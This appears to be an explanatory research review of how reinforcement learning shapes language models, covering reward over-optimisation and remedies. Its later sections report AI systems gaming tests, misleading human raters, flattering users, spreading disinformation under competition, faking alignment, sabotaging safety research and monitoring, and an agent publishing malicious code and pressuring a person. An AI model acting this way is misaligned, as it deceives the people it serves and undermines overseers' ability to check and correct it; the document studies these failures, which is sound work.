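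It is just as hard to tell when a strategy is new. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after a Qwen model's training. In 12.7% of the later solutions, the model used a strategy that appeared in none of its 16 earlier solutions to the same question. For one programming question, all 16 earlier solutions compared pairs of positions directly, but 11 of the later ones used binary search, which is faster. However, a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 solutions 44% of the time, so some of these strategies were probably rare before training rather than absent. The paper also proves that pass@k can rise or fall when training only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has.

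Other disagreements are factual. Researchers can measure whether pass@k rises or falls for a particular model and training recipe, and results so far vary. They can also check how often a base model's correct answers rest on sound reasoning, though they need better graders. The most important open question is what happens with the much longer and more varied training that leading companies use. These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and most ran for a few hundred steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

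The definition matters less for superhuman performance. If a base model would write a correct fifty-step proof once in 10^15 attempts, nobody will ever see it do so. A training process that raised the chance to one half would be as useful as one that created the ability from nothing. We can't tell from the theorems proved in 2026 how often this happens, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how their base models would do on the same problems.

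### Where a training run levels off

Even a model that keeps finding successes eventually stops improving. The S-shaped curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* flattens at a ceiling, A. In the study's longest run, an 8-billion-weight model trained on mathematics for 100,000 hours of processor time, and the fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5% and a steepness, B, of 1.7. At that steepness, a model that makes half its eventual gain with computation C_mid makes 76% of it with twice as much computation, 91% with four times and 98% with ten times.

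Forecasts depend on the choice of curve. Developers usually fit pretraining results with a power law, which has no slow start. When the researchers fitted one to the first half of the long run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve everything rather than level off near 65%.

The ceiling depends on how developers train the model. Starting from a recipe similar to GRPO, the researchers tested changes to the method, and later varied the size of the run and the model:

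| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 52% to 61% | Not always better |
| A different rule for limiting updates | Much higher | Better |
| Larger batches of attempts | Higher | Slower at first |
| Longer responses, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Better |
| Writing attempts and updating weights continuously | About the same | Much better |
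| A different way of scaling the advantages | About the same | About the same |
| More attempts per question but fewer questions | About the same | About the same |

The arithmetic has a large effect because one program generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and small rounding differences between them distort the ratio of token probabilities that each update uses. The rule for limiting updates matters because clipping in GRPO and DAPO can stop the model from learning from a token. CISPO, the rule that worked best, limits how much such a token counts but still lets the model learn from it.

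The researchers then combined the best choices and undid them one at a time. This time, each change mostly affected speed and hardly moved the ceiling. Precise arithmetic, which had raised the original recipe's ceiling by 9 points, made little difference to the finished recipe with the 8-billion-weight model, though it still helped a larger one. The good choices seem to compensate when one of them is removed, so a claim that some choice raises the ceiling holds only for a particular recipe.

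Short tests can also favour the wrong choice. Larger batches and longer responses look worse early in training, so a developer who could only do a short run would probably reject them.

Model size made one of the biggest differences. The researchers applied the finished recipe to Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion of its weights for each token. Scout overtook the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, and its fitted ceiling was much higher. This agrees with the miniature chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which models with lower pretraining loss ended up better after the same reinforcement learning. A ceiling in one run therefore doesn't prove that the method has reached its limit. The curve also assumes a fixed set of problems, and these runs repeated the same set of about 53,000 many times.

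It can be hard to tell whether a run has a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, researchers compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, and both matched those steps almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, almost doubling the computation, the run on mathematics alone followed the simpler rule more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

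The researchers prove that both rules are good approximations over a short stretch of training, so early results can't easily distinguish them. The simpler rule must eventually fail because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

### Loss of diversity

As training continues, a model's attempts also become more alike. Zhang and colleagues compared the first 300 characters of 16 solutions to each problem. On average, the base model produced 15.6 different openings and the trained model produced 3.2. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, the base model used three strategies in 16 solutions, and the trained model used only one of them.

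A metric that scores each attempt separately does not reward variety. If the model uses one working method more than another, training reinforces that method more often. Some loss of variety is a sign of improvement, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. The loss becomes a problem when the model stops using a rare method that a harder question needs. Similar attempts also give GRPO less training signal, because the attempts in a group are more likely to all succeed or all fail.

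Making the model's choices more random doesn't solve this. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of trained models until their outputs were about as unpredictable as the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook them. Making each token less predictable doesn't necessarily bring back a method the model has stopped using.

Yue and colleagues also found that making 32 attempts per question during training, instead of 8, raised pass@k a little. Adding a small KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to the varied outputs it started with, greatly lowered pass@128 and left first-attempt success about the same.

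The token-borrowing experiment suggests that a model could keep more variety without losing much accuracy. With 256 attempts, the base model using borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, a difference of 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). The lead over the base model alone was almost as large but could have been due to chance. Choosing at random between complete solutions by the two models, in proportions that gave about the same first-attempt success, reached only 61.5%. Borrowing tokens requires running both models at every step, so it is more useful as a diagnosis than as a practical method.

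Training can make a model lose whole skills as well as variety within a task. When Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had done well, while the Qwen models lost very little. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, training on the same mathematics problems improved both Qwen and Gemma at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Reinforcement learning raises the average score over the training tasks, so performance can fall on a few of them if larger gains on others outweigh the loss. The score also doesn't reflect losses in skills that those tasks never test.

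## What happens when the metric departs from what people want?

Most metrics only approximate what people want, so a model can earn a superhuman score without performing the intended task at a superhuman level. Suppose a base model solves a hard programming problem once in a million attempts and exploits a flaw in the tests to pass once in a thousand. Both kinds of attempt score 1. The standard objective preserves the base model's relative probabilities for outputs with equal scores, so the trained model will exploit the flaw a thousand times as often as it solves the problem. On an easier problem that the base model solves half the time, the same flaw would account for only about one in 500 passing attempts.

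Researchers call this reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The example suggests that the danger is greatest on the tasks where developers hope to exceed human performance, because legitimate successes are rarest there.

### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the founding measurement of this effect in language models. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised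 a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses and software keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score then follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where zero is the starting model's average. The number α sets the early rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared.

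The KL divergence for best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 responses would raise the gold score by 1 point. Choosing the best of 22,000 would raise it by only 0.75, and the best of 24 million would not raise it at all. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

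For reinforcement learning, they found a different curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where d is the model's distance from its starting point. The values of α and β also depend on the method. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further than the other method does for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

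The gold score can fall only if the proxy gets less reliable as the model's outputs become less like those the proxy was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Simple random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the errors vary as much as real quality does, about half of each point gained on the proxy is real improvement, so the gold score keeps rising.

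Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Making the language model five times as large left the peak at about the same distance. The experiments measured only the gap between a proxy and the gold model, not the gap between human ratings and what people really want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate their graders.

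Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The main gap in the original study was how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an approximate upper limit on the real gain:

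σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

K is the KL divergence, so d = √K. M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt, and σ measures how much responses vary in quality. The limit rises in proportion to d while K is smaller than log(pM). Once K exceeds log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information for further improvement.

Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful K by about 2.3, which in best-of-n selection is enough to choose among ten times as many responses. The real gain grows much more slowly. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit on that gain by only 41%.

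The derivation assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, which isn't true of real text. But Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their curve explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. So if only people can judge a task, pushing a model far beyond its starting point may take an enormous amount of data.

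### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Software tests verify a program only on the cases they cover. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, but based the reward on only the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people checking programs in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 tests, mostly simple ones.

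Training barely increased the share of programs that passed the full set of tests, but the incorrect programs became better at passing tests that people wrote later, which the model had never seen. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the tests written by the person checking it but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the checker's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so people had to rely more on tests.

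A verifier that checks only the final answer leaves another gap, because the reasoning before the answer may have nothing to do with it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this in two ways. The first was to cut off the model's chain of thought after each token and make it answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens, and T is the length of the whole chain, the importance of the reasoning is

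(1/T) × sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A value near zero means the model had effectively chosen its answer before it started reasoning. The second measure tested whether the reasoning was complete enough for someone else to follow. The researchers removed the answer from the text and asked GPT-4o mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. If both attempts gave the same answer, the reasoning counted as sufficient.

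Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle improved its accuracy, but the importance of its reasoning fell on 19 kinds and the sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On the puzzles where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

The answers marked correct on these puzzles were in fact correct, so this isn't cheating in the ordinary sense, but people can't use the reasoning to check an answer or find out how the model reached it. The problem should be smaller on tasks that need more computation than a single forward pass can supply, because the model then has to use its chain of thought.

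### Convincing the raters

Human approval is easier to exploit than a good set of tests, since a model can raise it by being right or by sounding right. Wen and colleagues tested this with programming tasks and questions about long passages. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to judge whether an answer was right and ten minutes to judge a program. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots.

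| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, approval rose while correctness hardly changed. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, quoted the passage selectively and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

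Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, and the general reward model came from a widely used source of human ratings. The experiment used small models and strict time limits, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or more careful raters. But people who check a superhuman model's work will often also have too little time or knowledge to find its mistakes.

A milder version of the problem appeared in a commercial model in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it thought its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automatic tests and trials with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but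 OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

### Competing for an audience

When several companies train models on the same audience's reactions, each has a reason to accept some dishonesty to beat the others. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this kind of competition in sales, elections and social media. Two models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of messages about real products, candidates and news stories. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages and, in a second version, also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

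The table shows the results of that second version. The gain is how far a trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%. The other columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product in the sales task, or as disinformation in the election and social media tasks.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
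|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper emphasises relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation from Qwen on social media. That is a large change of about 32 extra posts out of 1,024. But the increases in misleading sales pitches were only about four in 1,024, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its win rate rose. The abstract also pairs some gains with increases in misbehaviour from a different model or training method. For example, it lists Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

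The experiment shows that competition can make a model less honest, but not that it always does. In the one case El and Zou checked, the simulated audience was a reasonable guide to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time. Real audiences seem unlikely to punish the dishonesty, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments hardly noticed false claims.

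### From gaming scores to other misbehaviour

Learning to exploit a reward can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, using either specially written documents or a prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it learned to cheat on them routinely.

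The model also began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded, such as cooperating with hackers, framing colleagues and interfering with monitoring. It pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses on one test and tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of cases on another. Ordinary training on human feedback did not fully stop the misbehaviour when the model worked as an agent. The researchers gave the model information on how to cheat, so the experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it starts in normal training.

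Anthropic found three ways to reduce the other misbehaviour that can develop when a model learns to cheat its grader: preventing the cheating, making training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model still cheats just as much, but it misbehaves much less in other ways. This is probably because cheating no longer breaks the rules, so learning to cheat doesn't strengthen a general tendency to behave badly.

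Anthropic reports that it can be hard to predict which inoculation prompts will work, and that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened their effect. Permission to reward hack also seems to work less well as background knowledge than as a prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then training it on 103 programming problems whose deliberately incorrect tests rewarded cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

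### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks this kind of training could end in disaster. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano telling a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could not stop them. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance for the next year alone closer to 10% than to 1%.

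Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. As long as people can catch bad behaviour, the model may score best by behaving well. But a model much more capable than its graders might score higher by deceiving them or taking control of the grading.

Christiano's example is a Claude-based agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating. To complete its task, it published malicious code, hid the evidence and used a false identity to pressure the person responsible for the software. This shows that a model can pursue an assigned goal by harmful means, but not that reward hacking in training caused the behaviour or that the model had goals of its own. Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements that no experiment has tested.

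The best reply to this warning comes from *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), published a year before it. The paper argues that even an AI with very strange motivations can follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On this view, developers need each generation of models to be safe enough to help make the next one safe, even if its goals don't match human values exactly. The behavior of current models gives this some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned", though Hubinger is still very worried about future ones.

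Christiano also hopes that AI systems will help solve the problem, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether good behaviour will persist as models improve. This is hard to settle in advance because the most important situations are those where a model could get away with disobeying, and developers can't safely let a powerful model practise in them.

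### Remedies

The clearest evidence supports using a better verifier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of the weaker rewards, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Anthropic's results also suggest that preventing reward hacking prevents the wider misbehaviour it leads to. But it is hard to find a verifier's flaws before the model does. Formal proof comes closest to solving this problem, because people mainly have to check that the theorem states what they meant.

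If people supply the score, developers can collect new judgements during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the gold score. By this formula, going from one round to two raises the score as much as going from two to four. The estimate depends on α and β staying the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

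Using several metrics makes it harder to exploit any one of them. If a response's reward is the lowest score from five reward models, a flawed response gets a high reward only if all five overrate it. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining reward models, or marking down responses whose quality is uncertain, reduces over-optimisation. This works less well if the reward models make the same mistakes, as they may when they are trained on the same judgements. A second metric can also reward something the first doesn't measure. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that was important and sufficient, both qualities improved and accuracy stayed about the same. Briefly training the model to imitate good reasoning before reinforcement learning also helped. But the GPT-4o update shows that a badly chosen extra metric can make a model worse.

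Developers commonly limit how far finetuning moves a model from the base model, but the evidence for using a KL penalty to do this is mixed. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. El and Zou cite a study in which a similar penalty reduced the spread of misbehaviour from narrow finetuning but also made the models perform worse. Any such limit also restricts how much a model can improve, which matters if the aim is to go far beyond human work.

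Stopping training early avoids the decline after the peak, provided developers can tell where the peak is. They can't tell from the training score, which may keep rising while quality falls, so they need an independent measure, such as hidden tests or human judgements of new cases. Human judgements are useful only if the judges can recognise good work. In the reading task, raters with three minutes accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, although groups of three to five readers with no time limit had established the right ones.

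Automatic lie detection doesn't yet fill this gap. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but it did little better than chance on flawed programs that came from ordinary training.
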